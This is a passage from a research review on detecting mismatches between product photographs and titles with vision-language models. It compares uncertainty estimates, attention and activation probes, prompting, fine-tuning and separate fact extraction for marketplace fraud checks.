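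If VLMs add up the evidence from the image and the text, as Barua and colleagues found, a conflict between two clear inputs should reduce token confidence. In the earlier shoe example, the preferred answer had a probability of 73% when the title and photograph contradicted each other, but would have had 99.9% if they had agreed. If one input is much stronger, say 6 against 1 in log-odds, the probability is still 99.3%, because the weaker input barely lowers it. The formula does not predict whether the model will say that a title and photograph match.

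Stated confidence may not fall even when token confidence does, because the two often diverge. CLASH could test this directly, because each altered caption has an original version. Researchers could ask a model what colour the fire hydrant is, first with a caption that says "red" and then with one that says "yellow", and record both kinds of confidence each time.

Such a test should include large recent models. The experiments on damaged images, missing images and the role of reasoning all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in VL-Calibration had 30 billion. Most of the evidence on larger commercial models only compares confidence with accuracy. In those comparisons, o3 was much better calibrated than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.1, a later model, was often wrong at its highest confidence when it judged legal evidence. Findings from one small model may not hold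 even for another of the same size, since Kim and colleagues' results for LLaVA and Qwen differ so much.

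## Catching confident errors with uncertainty, attention and internal signals

A VLM's confidence often stays high when its answer is wrong, so researchers have looked for signs of error in how much its answers vary, where its attention goes and what its activations contain. They have tested the resulting detectors mostly on ordinary errors, such as invented objects and wrong answers about pictures. We therefore have to infer from what a detector measures how well it would work on contradictory listings.

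### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

One simple check is to ask the same question several times. If the answers disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem for text-only models. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. They then calculated

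$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{i} P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

where *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i*. When a model's probabilities aren't available, the share of the samples in each group works about as well.

Suppose a marketplace asks a model ten times whether a photo of a running shoe matches the title "Men's Leather Oxford Dress Shoes". Five answers of "yes" and five of "no" give an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible with two groups of answers. Seven and three give 0.61. If all ten answers are "yes", they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score zero, so the score can't distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one that is consistently right.

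Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They state that it doesn't help with systematic errors. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning. Many of the errors in those tests must therefore have varied between samples. The researchers had withheld the reference texts for the questions to make confabulations more common.

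In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied stable errors separately, again in text-only models. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. This gap follows partly from the definition, since semantic entropy detects errors by variation in meaning and the self-consistent errors were selected for lacking it. The
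 effect of model size is more informative. On science questions, larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so resampling may miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Agreement between samples is still useful, though imperfect, evidence that an answer is right. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested three older VLMs and found that when all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

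The sampling settings can also hide doubt. In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, a model counts four baseball players in a picture of three and gives "Four" a probability of 92%. Their top-p of 0.9 would leave "Four" as the only option, even though they suggest that repeated samples would switch between three and four and expose the error. Farquhar and colleagues used the same top-p, so on a yes-or-no question their ten samples would all match whether the model was 91% or 99.9% sure.

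### Changing the image and the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (*VL-Uncertainty*, 2024) varied the input to try to make stable errors change. They blurred the image to five degrees and had a small language model reword the question five times. They then paired each blurred image with a reworded question, grouped the five answers by meaning and calculated the entropy as before. If the entropy was above 1, they classified the original answer as a hallucination.

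On the 218 open-ended questions in MM-Vet, the method judged correctly 82.1% of the time whether LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer was wrong, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy. On the multiple-choice benchmark ScienceQA, it improved on semantic entropy by less than three percentage points for nine of the ten models.

The 82.1% is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of several settings tested on the same questions. Using a larger model to reword the questions reduced it to 73.4%, and a slightly narrower range of blurring reduced it to 74.3%. Because the result varies this much with the settings, a fair test needs questions that weren't used to choose them.

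The fixed threshold also makes the method useless for yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, the entropy can't exceed about 0.69 using natural logarithms, or 1 using base 2. Neither limit is above the threshold, so the method would accept every "yes, they match", even if the five answers were split three to two.

With a lower threshold, blurring might expose some contradictions. Pan and colleagues found that blurring made Qwen3-VL stop giving the answer supported by the image when clear text contradicted it. A model that calls the item a running shoe might switch to "Oxford" as the photograph gets blurrier, which would raise the entropy. But a model that already follows the title probably wouldn't switch, and one that judges the photograph and title to match might do so at every level of blur. Rewording the question wouldn't help much as long as the title still contains "Oxford".

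*VLM-UQBench* (2026) comes closer to testing conflicts, with 122 items whose uncertainty arises from the image and question together. It reports that, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy separated most of these items from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.78, and a smaller group of 20 with an AUROC of 0.89. However, the items are uncertain rather than contradictory. A model whose answers vary on an ambiguous question may still answer consistently when a clear photograph and a clear title disagree.

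### Twelve models compared

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tested training-free methods on 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how well seven of the methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. The second column shows how many times the model must run for each answer.

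| Method | Runs | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, long answers | AUROC, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Highest token entropy, separate run | 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
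| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best method reached 0.74 and the worst 0.59. VL-Uncertainty did no better overall than semantic entropy, so this wider test didn't reproduce the large gains in the original paper.

Kernel language entropy uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy but allows for partial agreement. For example, "a red running shoe" implies "a running shoe", but not the other way round. Semantic entropy puts these answers in separate groups, as if they disagreed completely, while kernel language entropy treats them as related. This helps with free-form answers but not when all ten samples are identical. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the samples fell into an average of only 1.4 and 2.3 groups. A yes-or-no question about a listing would probably produce just as little variation.

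Token entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. Seifi and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on one word and so hides most of the uncertainty. Token entropy was much more informative when they ran the model a second time at a temperature of 1. On short answers, the second run raised the AUROC of the highest token entropy from 0.62 to 0.75, almost as good as kernel language entropy with a fraction of the computation.

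For P(true), the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "true". The average AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for those with at least 26 billion parameters, while that of the best sampling method hardly changed with size. For the shoe listing, though, judging whether "yes, they match" is true is nearly the same task as answering the original question, so a model that missed the mismatch once could easily miss it again.

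Seifi and colleagues got their best result by using token entropy for short answers and P(true) for longer ones, and by also flagging any question to which the model replied "UNKNOWN" when given that option. This raised the average AUROC to 0.79 with only three runs per answer. The "UNKNOWN" option helped because models sometimes chose it on questions where the other scores gave no warning.

### What attention can and cannot show

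Mann and colleagues used 3,090 questions to test whether a heat map showing a model's attention on the right part of a picture is evidence that its answer is sound. They found no measurable relationship between whether the answer was right and either the number of separate areas that received attention or how widely attention was spread. The correlations were 0.001 and −0.012 respectively, where 0 means no linear relationship.

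Attention shows where a model gets information, but not whether the model interprets that information correctly. When asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a red collar, PaliGemma, a small model from Google, focused its attention tightly on one area of the photograph but answered "No", even though the collar was clearly visible. Hiding the parts of the image that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in two models, so attention did generally matter to the answers. A more complex classifier trained on attention from all layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725, so attention patterns contain some information about errors that simple measures of focus miss.

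Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used attention differently. Instead of asking where in the image it goes, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measured how much of it goes to words the model has already written. Their idea is that a model describing a table with cups may add a bottle because bottles fit the description so far, even if the picture shows none. For an object at position *k* in the answer, the Prelim Attention Score is

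$$s_k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j<k} A_h(k,j)$$

where *j* runs over the earlier words of the answer, *A* is the attention those words receive when the model processes the object's name, and *H* is the number of attention heads in the layer, normally the first. A higher score means a greater risk that the object is invented.

On captions from three older models with 7 billion parameters, the score averaged an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.80 for the best earlier method. Computing it takes no extra model runs. But in the paper's own tests, attention to the user's instruction worked almost as well, although it has no obvious connection with whether a model invents objects.

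In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton (2026) used only a word's position in the caption to predict whether the object it named was invented. This had an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, against 0.81 for the Prelim Attention Score. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, where each word has more earlier words to attend to, which suggests that the attention score can rise simply because of position.

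To separate position from content, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and recalculated its Prelim Attention Score. They then replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the picture, which kept the object in roughly the same place. Position accounted for about 98% of the drop in the score. In a setting designed to break the usual link between position and hallucination, detectors that depend on position fell to near chance. The score may still contain useful information in newer models, since it beat position alone by about three points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

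An object's position in a caption can reverse the apparent link between image attention and whether the object is real. Suppose real objects receive 60% image attention early in a caption and 20% late, while invented ones receive 65% and 25%. If 90% of the real objects come early and 80% of the invented ones come late, real objects average 56% and invented ones 33%. Low image attention then looks like a sign of invention, although invented objects receive more image attention than real ones both early and late. *HaloProbe* (2026) found a reversal of this kind in actual captions.

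The Prelim Attention Score has a more basic problem with product listings. It counts only attention to earlier words in the answer, so an opening "Yes" scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. If a longer answer takes "Oxford" from the title, the attention goes to the input text, which the score doesn't count. The laboratory's news release, reported by Clark (2026) in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, suggests eventual uses in medical imaging and document analysis. But so far the researchers have tested the score only on objects in captions of everyday photographs, and they leave question answering for future work.

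### Two kinds of mirage in the activations

Hua and colleagues showed that probes can distinguish matching from mismatched inputs, so a model's activations are a more promising place to look for confident errors. *Mirage Probes* tests whether activations can be used to detect when a model given an image has answered much as it would have without one.

To label answers as mirages or genuine, the researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled an answer a mirage if the two answers agreed and used similar words. If the model without the image replied that it couldn't answer, they labelled the answer with the image as genuine. They also reworded each question four times to find cases where a small wording change turned one kind of answer into the other. Training a probe on these pairs makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising the topic.

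The main results come from Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. On three benchmarks combined, simple probes trained on the pairs were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answer was right 65% of the time for Ovis and 52% for Qwen. The activations therefore contain information that the wording doesn't, but not enough for a reliable detector.

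Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image. It scored 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen, and at least 96% for both on questions about X-rays and other scans. These figures are inflated because the researchers created the labels by comparing the same two runs, so the probe had access to the comparison that defined the right answer. The probe also requires running the model again without the image.

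*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages arise in two ways. With *textual biases*, the model gets the answer from the question without using visual information. With *spurious images*, the question leads the model to form a false internal picture, and the model bases its answer on that. The distinction would matter for prevention, because removing questions that models can answer from the text would reduce the first kind but might not affect the second.

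The evidence for two mechanisms comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. Probes usually did best on the scans, where the questions are short and give little away. To measure how much the text helps, the researchers compared the model's probability for the correct answer *a* after reading the question *Q* with its probability after reading only "What is the answer?", written here as *Q*₀:

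$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a \mid Q) - \log p(a \mid Q_0)$$

Ovis averaged 1.20 on the academic questions in MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the scans, which means the question made the correct answer less likely. The model still produced mirages on the scans, which the researchers take as a sign that it was relying on something other than clues in the text.

That hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has observed the false internal pictures directly. The benchmarks also differ in subject and format, and either could affect how easy mirages are to detect. The researchers also trained separate probes for questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't. This should have raised accuracy if each group had its own mechanism, but accuracy stayed around 60%. They suggest that people and models may need images for different things, and leave a causal test to future work.

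### Whether a probe works on new models and conflicts

A probe trained on one model can't simply be moved to another, because the two models' activations may differ in length and in what each number represents. A marketplace that changes its model would need to train and test the probe again. If it uses a commercial model through an interface that returns only text, it can't use a probe.

Even within one model, a probe's performance depends on the questions. Mann and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were right. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.97 for Qwen2-VL. On two sets of more varied questions, the model's output confidence did better than the probe in three of six comparisons. The paper also reports identical probe scores for the yes-or-no questions and a set of 90 open-ended questions.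 Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance, so the open-ended results are weak evidence that the probes transfer to other kinds of questions.

Tan and colleagues tested more directly whether probes transfer across question topics, using text-only models. On self-consistent errors, probes had AUROCs of 0.75–0.86 when training and test questions came from the same collection. When the probes were trained on science and tested on trivia, or the reverse, AUROCs fell to 0.69–0.79, still much better than semantic entropy on the same errors.

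Adding a second model's activations raised the results to between 0.81 and 0.93 within one collection. One reason is that models often make different stable errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. Two VLMs may share more errors on contradictory listings if both have learned to merge images with text, so this figure should be tested before it is applied to them.

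It is even less certain that a detector built for one kind of conflict would work on another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined how models respond when an image conflicts with their knowledge of the world. It first studied objects in unusual colours, then found a similar mechanism for pictures such as a cube-shaped watermelon and a snowman in a desert. But it repeated the whole search on the new pictures, with only 17 to 33 examples per model. The result suggests that different conflicts involve similar processes, but it doesn't show that a detector would transfer between them.

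*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) measures conflict more directly, by calculating a score from the features in which the model has combined image and text, on the theory that contradictory inputs leave traces there. For a marketplace, the most useful test would be to develop such a score, or a probe, on listings with the wrong product type and then try it on listings with wrong colours, wrong quantities or missing accessories. The test should also include consistent listings, to measure false alarms.

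### Choosing a confidence threshold

Whatever the detector measures, someone has to decide which scores are good enough. A strict confidence threshold accepts fewer errors but sends more correct answers to a person. If a review costs *R*, a wrongly accepted answer costs *E* and the confidence score *c* is well calibrated, accepting the answer is cheaper when

$$c > 1-\frac{R}{E}$$

With a review cost of $2 and an error cost of $40, the threshold is 95%. The rule accepts too many errors if the model is overconfident, so a business would first have to check the scores against a sample of its own cases.

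Seifi and colleagues measured the trade-off by allowing at most 20% of accepted answers to be wrong. Within that limit, kernel language entropy accepted 46% of all answers on average. The models were right on 61% of the questions, so about 610 of 1,000 typical answers would be right. The method would accept about 460 of the 1,000, including up to 92 wrong ones, and reject the other 540.

| | Accepted | Sent to a person |
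|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 368 | 242 |
| Wrong answers | 92 | 298 |

A perfect ranking would have accepted about 760 answers within the same limit, including all 610 right ones. Even the 46% is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each test after seeing which answers were right.

In a more realistic test, Seifi and colleagues set one threshold per model on a small sample and kept it fixed. Decisions based on kernel language entropy were right 70% of the time, compared with 61% for accepting every answer. Another problem with stated confidence is that 81% of the readable scores were at the maximum, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is ready for safe deployment. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026)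 also showed that an attacker can manipulate a model's confidence without changing its answer.

### Which limits are permanent

Some failures of repeated sampling are easy to reduce by taking more samples and using a higher top-p, which would reveal uncertainty that the usual settings hide. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95%, there is a 60% chance that ten unrestricted samples will all be "Yes", but less than a 1% chance that 100 will. These changes can't help if the model gives "Yes" practically all the probability, because a method that looks only for variation in the answers will miss an error that never varies.

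Probes can detect a mismatch even when every answer is the same, because the model's activations may still contain signs of it. So far, researchers have trained probes on small or artificial datasets, and often on older models. Better data could fix much of this, but a probe still can't detect a mismatch that leaves no trace in the activations, such as a charger missing from a small photograph.

Any detector that only predicts whether an answer is right will also miss contradictions that don't make the answer wrong. If a shopper asks what colour the shoe in a product photo is and the model correctly says "red", even a perfect detector would accept the answer, although the product title describes a different shoe. Catching the mismatch requires checking whether the image and text agree.

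## Prompting, fine-tuning and separate comparison: what improves detection

A marketplace that wants a model to compare a listing's photograph with its title can start by changing the prompt, which requires no training and works even on commercial models that outsiders can't modify. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but it requires examples and computing time and can make the model worse at other tasks. The marketplace can also have the unmodified model extract facts from the photograph and the title separately, then use an ordinary program to compare them.

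### Prompts and marked images

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on three skills that gave models trouble: judging whether numbers are plausible, reading text in one part of an image, and applying marketplace rules. Step-by-step prompting has the model explain its reasoning. Marking draws boxes around regions of the image. MM-CoT ("multimodal interleaved chain of thought") uses both in two rounds. The table gives accuracy, with light fine-tuning for comparison.

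| Method | Numbers (%) | Text in a region (%) | Rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61.2 | 58.7 | 49.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| Marked regions | 62.4 | 60.9 | 48.6 |
| Reasoning and marked regions | 61.8 | 59.3 | 50.1 |
| MM-CoT | 65.3 | 61.7 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 questions | 63.5 | 60.2 | 49.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly with rules but hurt reading, while marking regions did the reverse. That makes some sense, because reasoning can't correct a word the model has misread, and a box around a logo doesn't give the model a marketplace's rules. None of these changes exceeds 2.4 points, whereas MM-CoT gained between 3.0 and 4.4.

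The starting score of 49.1% for rules is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's other results. All five of the benchmark's reasoning tasks involve rules, and the weakest of the 13 models averages 54.0% on them. The prompting experiment must therefore have used other models, other questions or different scoring. The differences between rows are more useful than the scores themselves, but they concern marketplace rules more than mismatches between a photograph and a title.

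### How MM-CoT works

Yan and colleagues published a two-stage method called MM-CoT in February 2025, along with MMIR, their benchmark of pages with planted errors. Tian and colleagues later presented MM-CoT as their own proposal. In Yan and colleagues' version, the model first lists its five best guesses about where the error is, with reasons. A second model, o1-mini, matches these guesses to elements of the page, and software draws boxes around those elements. The first model then receives the marked page and its earlier reasoning, and answers again.

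On the shoe listing, the model might flag the thick rubber sole as doubtful in the first round. In the second round, the image would have a box around the sole, and the model could check the sole against the word "Oxford". If the model flags nothing about the shoe in the first round, the boxes will go somewhere else and the second round probably won't help.

The next table shows how marked regions alone and MM-CoT changed accuracy on MMIR, in percentage points.

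| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Marked regions | MM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51.4 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | +5.3 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.6 | +0.1 | +4.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.7 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 14.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

MM-CoT beat all the other prompting methods for only three of the six models, although Yan and colleagues write that it beat them all. GPT-4o did better with marked regions alone, InternVL2.5 gained 2.2 points from step-by-step reasoning, and Phi-3.5 did slightly better with reasoning and marks in a single round. For o1, MM-CoT's gain was less than one question out of 534. o1 already reasons at length before it answers, so a second round may have little to add, and the same could be true of newer reasoning models.

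These gains also depend on the benchmark's reference data, which supplied the positions of the boxes, so no model had to locate the doubtful element in the image. A marketplace wouldn't have that data for a product photograph, and GPT-5 drew accurate boxes around caption errors less than a fifth of the time in the GAVEL test. The models were also told that every page contained an error, so the gains don't show that MM-CoT helps them detect a mismatch without that information.

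Tian and colleagues report that MM-CoT improved GPT-4o by 4.4 points, although GPT-4o isn't one of their 13 models. Yan and colleagues found the same gain for GPT-4o on different questions. The match may be a coincidence, but it is safer not to count the two figures as independent confirmation until someone repeats the experiment.

Adding one sentence to the prompt takes much less computation than a second round. Deng and colleagues told models to focus on the image, which raised accuracy on photographs with misleading descriptions from 28.7% to 34.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8% to 54.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. On documents, the same instruction slightly lowered both models' average accuracy across matching, misleading and irrelevant texts. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* tests a prompt that has the model first check whether the image contains what the question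 mentions, and reports that the effect depends heavily on the model.

### Fine-tuning on contradictory captions

Fine-tuning can have a far larger effect. Popordanoska and colleagues trained two models that did badly on CLASH, using similar examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training took one pass through the data on a single graphics processor. Each example was equally likely to show the altered or the original caption, so that the models wouldn't learn to report a conflict every time.

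The researchers began with about 30,000 generated examples. Automatic checks for ambiguous wording, synonyms and similar faults left about 15,000. They trained each model once on the full set and once on the filtered set. The models answered the test questions in their own words.

| Model | Training examples | Conflicts reported (%) | Right on consistent pairs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
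| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 0.0 | 92.8 | 46.4 |
| | 15,000 filtered | 76.9 | 91.2 | 84.1 |
| | 30,000 unfiltered | 51.8 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl-1 | none | 6.6 | 31.6 | 19.1 |
| | 15,000 filtered | 57.5 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| | 30,000 unfiltered | 50.6 | 75.1 | 62.9 |

Although LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, training on the filtered set brought it close to GPT-5, which detected 81.2% of the same conflicts without special training. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly flagged at most 8.8% of consistent pairs, so the training hadn't simply made it flag pairs whether or not they conflicted.

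Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. The evidence is strong for LLaVA-1.5, where adding the rejected examples lowered detection by 25 points. For mPLUG-Owl, the unfiltered set gave slightly lower detection but a better average, because the model did much better on consistent pairs.

The training reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on other tasks, a result reported only in the appendix. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 43.9% on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA's questions about everyday scenes. mPLUG-Owl improved on both, but from very low scores. For a general-purpose model, Popordanoska and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary questions into the training data. A marketplace could instead use the trained version only for checking listings, where the lost skills would matter less.

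### Whether the training carries over

The CLASH test questions came from the same process as the training examples, so the 76.9% shows how well LLaVA-1.5 learned this kind of conflict, not how it would handle others. A seller's mistakes, for example, won't look much like a COCO caption with one word changed. CLASH's 271 captions with wrong positions would have been a harder test, but CLASH tried them only on models that had not been fine-tuned. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained on wrong objects and colours would notice that a caption has put the dog on the wrong side of the man. Another useful test would be to run the fine-tuned model without the photographs. If it still reported many of the conflicts, it would be recognising the style of the altered captions.

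The appendix gives some evidence on whether a model that learns to report contradictions also invents fewer objects. On POPE, the trained LLaVA-1.5 got worse in two of the three settings (from 89.6% to 83.4% and from 86.2% to 84.1%) and slightly better in the hardest (from 79.7% to 81.0%). mPLUG-Owl improved in all three, but it had scored below 36% on yes-or-no questions before training, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give usable answers. The LLaVA result suggests that reporting contradictions and avoiding invented objects are at least partly separate skills.

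Deng and colleagues found better evidence of carry-over, but for a different skill. They fine-tuned two models on only 1,000 examples, divided equally among pure text, ordinary questions about images, and questions with matching, misleading or irrelevant descriptions. Both models learned to rely less on text, even when it was right. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with misleading descriptions rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with matching descriptions fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 82.7% with misleading descriptions and fell from 92.8% to 87.0% with matching ones.

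The training used everyday photographs, but LLaVA-NeXT also became much better at identifying the brand behind a web page, where its average accuracy across the three kinds of accompanying text rose from 46.4% to 72.3%. It gained 5.1 points on documents and only 0.6 on mathematics. A false brand name in a page's code is quite unlike a false description of a photograph, so the brand result suggests that models can learn to resist false text in general.

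That habit won't help a marketplace find the mismatched shoe listing. In this training, the right answer is always the one the image supports, so a model that learned this perfectly would answer "a running shoe" and never mention the title. Anyone fine-tuning a model therefore has to decide first whether it should resolve conflicts or report them, because the two goals require different answers to the same question.

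*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* compares two ways of training models to handle questions that assume something the picture doesn't show. For example, if a question asks the colour of a ball and the photograph shows only a surfing dog, the model should reply that there is no ball. The two methods were fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and reinforcement learning on 1,000, in which an answer earned +1 if it agreed with the reference answer and −1 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning reduced hallucination most, but it was limited to 1,000 examples because longer training made the models collapse. Fine-tuning was more stable. The photograph is always right in both cases, so neither method trains models to recognise when the image is wrong.

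Fine-tuning on 500 questions in CrossCheck-Bench helped much less, adding 2.3 points on numbers, 1.5 on reading and 0.4 on rules. The small number of examples may be one reason, but Deng and colleagues gained over 30 points with only twice as many. A more likely reason is that Deng's models had a single habit to learn, whereas a model that must decide whether a seller is piggybacking on a brand has to know facts about the brand and understand the rule, and 500 examples can't supply many facts.

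### SAVOR: looking again when unsure

*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) connects confidence training to a second look at the image. The model learns to give one confidence score for its whole answer and another for each visual detail, such as "red" or "running shoe". Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers and confidence that fits the outcome, and penalises high confidence in details that the image doesn't support.

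If the answer scores 0.5 or above, the system returns it. If it scores lower, the system finds the smallest rectangle of the image that received at least 10% of the model's attention, enlarges it and asks again. If the second answer scores 0.5 or above, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it replies that it isn't sure.

The second look occurred on 14.2% of prompts and increased the average response time by 16.5%. Training each model took about 36 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. SAVOR raised InternVL3-8B's F1 score on POPE (which penalizes both missed and invented objects) from 85.2 to 92.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 90.9, and SAVOR without the second look reached 90.5. The second look therefore seems to account for all of SAVOR's F1 advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

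The confidence results are less trustworthy. The trained InternVL3-8B answered 68.7% of the questions in HallusionBench correctly. Even if the 10% of answers it was least sure of were all wrong, withholding them would leave about 24% of the remaining answers wrong, but Ding and colleagues report 9.4%. The figure for the untrained model is impossible in the same way, so the accuracy and confidence figures can't both describe the same set of answers.

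Even if the scores are sound, SAVOR's design can miss contradictions, because a model that answers "Yes, the image matches the title" with a confidence of 0.9 never takes the second look. A less confident model would look more closely at the shoe, which might help if it had misread the photograph, but enlarging part of the picture doesn't make the model compare it with the title. The tests covered hallucination and general ability, not mismatched images and text, and Ding and colleagues list misleading language that contradicts the image among the remaining causes of failure.

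### Extracting facts separately

All the methods so far give the model the photograph and the title together, so the title can influence what the model reports about the photograph. A system can prevent this by running the model on the photograph alone, running it (or a cheaper text model) on the title alone, and storing both results in a fixed format that an ordinary program can compare. The clues that Tian and colleagues extracted to build CrossCheck-Bench already have a suitable format.

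For the shoe listing, the result might look like this:

| Attribute | Photograph alone | Title alone | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | running shoe | Oxford dress shoe | Types must be compatible | Conflict |
| Colour | red | not given | Compare only if both give a value | No comparison |
| Material | unclear | leather | Compare only if both give a value | No comparison |
| Wearer | unclear | men | Compare only if both give a value | No comparison |

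This arrangement prevents the model from producing the red leather Oxford with a sporty sole, because no step requires a single description of the shoe. It also prevents the model from favoring the image or the text without saying so, since the program compares them whether or not anyone asks and reports every conflict its rules cover. A reviewer can see which two values disagree and where each came from. The method needs no training and works with commercial models that return only text.

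The model can still misread images. If the photograph is so dark that the model mistakes the running shoe for a dress shoe, the two records agree and the program finds no contradiction. Separate extraction may even make misreadings more common, because the model reads the photograph in every honest listing without the matching text, which helped in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose the model reads each attribute correctly 95% of the time from photographs and 98% of the time from titles, and the errors are independent. Both readings of an attribute are right 93.1% of the time. If a consistent listing has five attributes to compare, the chance that all ten readings are right is 70%, so up to 30% of such listings would produce a false alarm. Comparing only the product type would reduce this to about 7%, but the program would miss a wrong colour or a missing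 charger.

The comparison rules can also cause errors. "Trainers" and "running shoe" are compatible, but a program that compares only the words will flag them as a conflict. A rule that treats all footwear as compatible will accept the Oxford. If nobody has written a rule for accessories, the missing charger goes unnoticed even when the model has correctly listed everything in the photograph. A language model could judge whether two values are compatible, which would save a lot of rule-writing, but its judgements would need checking too. Writing inside the photograph needs its own entry in the record, because a seller can print "genuine leather" on a picture as easily as in a title.

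Recent shopping systems use parts of this method, but the published results don't show how well the full method detects contradictions. For the image part, *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) has models list every attribute visible in a product's pictures, with an emphasis on leaving out anything the pictures don't support. It tests this on 1,000 human-verified examples.

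*AutoPKG* (2026), a system for building product databases, shows how a record that combines text and image can hide a conflict between them. The model receives both together, with instructions to cross-check them. If the text says "100% cotton" but the fabric looks shiny, the model should consider whether the material might be polyester or a blend. It then returns only the attribute values. That may be reasonable for a catalogue, but a record listing "cotton blend" no longer shows that the seller claimed pure cotton.

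*A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) comes closest to measuring a benefit, using a system that writes product descriptions from photographs. Predicting the product's attributes first and basing the text on them reduced the hallucination rate from 12.7% to 7.1%. This suggests that explicit facts can keep a model's text more faithful to the image. But the system had no seller's text to check against the photograph, and when it was unsure it tended to produce short, partly garbled descriptions.

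A fair test of separate extraction would use one model and one set of listings, some consistent and some not. The model would judge each listing's photograph and title together, then extract facts from the photograph and the title separately for a program to compare. Since separate extraction uses two model runs, the joint method should get two as well, perhaps with MM-CoT. The researchers should write the program's comparison rules before they see the test listings, because rules written afterwards would cover exactly the contradictions in the test.

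## Using these models where a mismatch may mean fraud

In a fraud check, a mismatch between a listing's photograph and its title is the evidence the operator wants. Tian and colleagues had this use in mind for their benchmark, and they note that people who see such a mismatch can flag possible fraud. If a VLM wrongly classifies the two as matching, the listing may go on sale without anyone looking at it. A shopper who gets a wrong answer about a shoe, by contrast, will probably notice when the parcel arrives.

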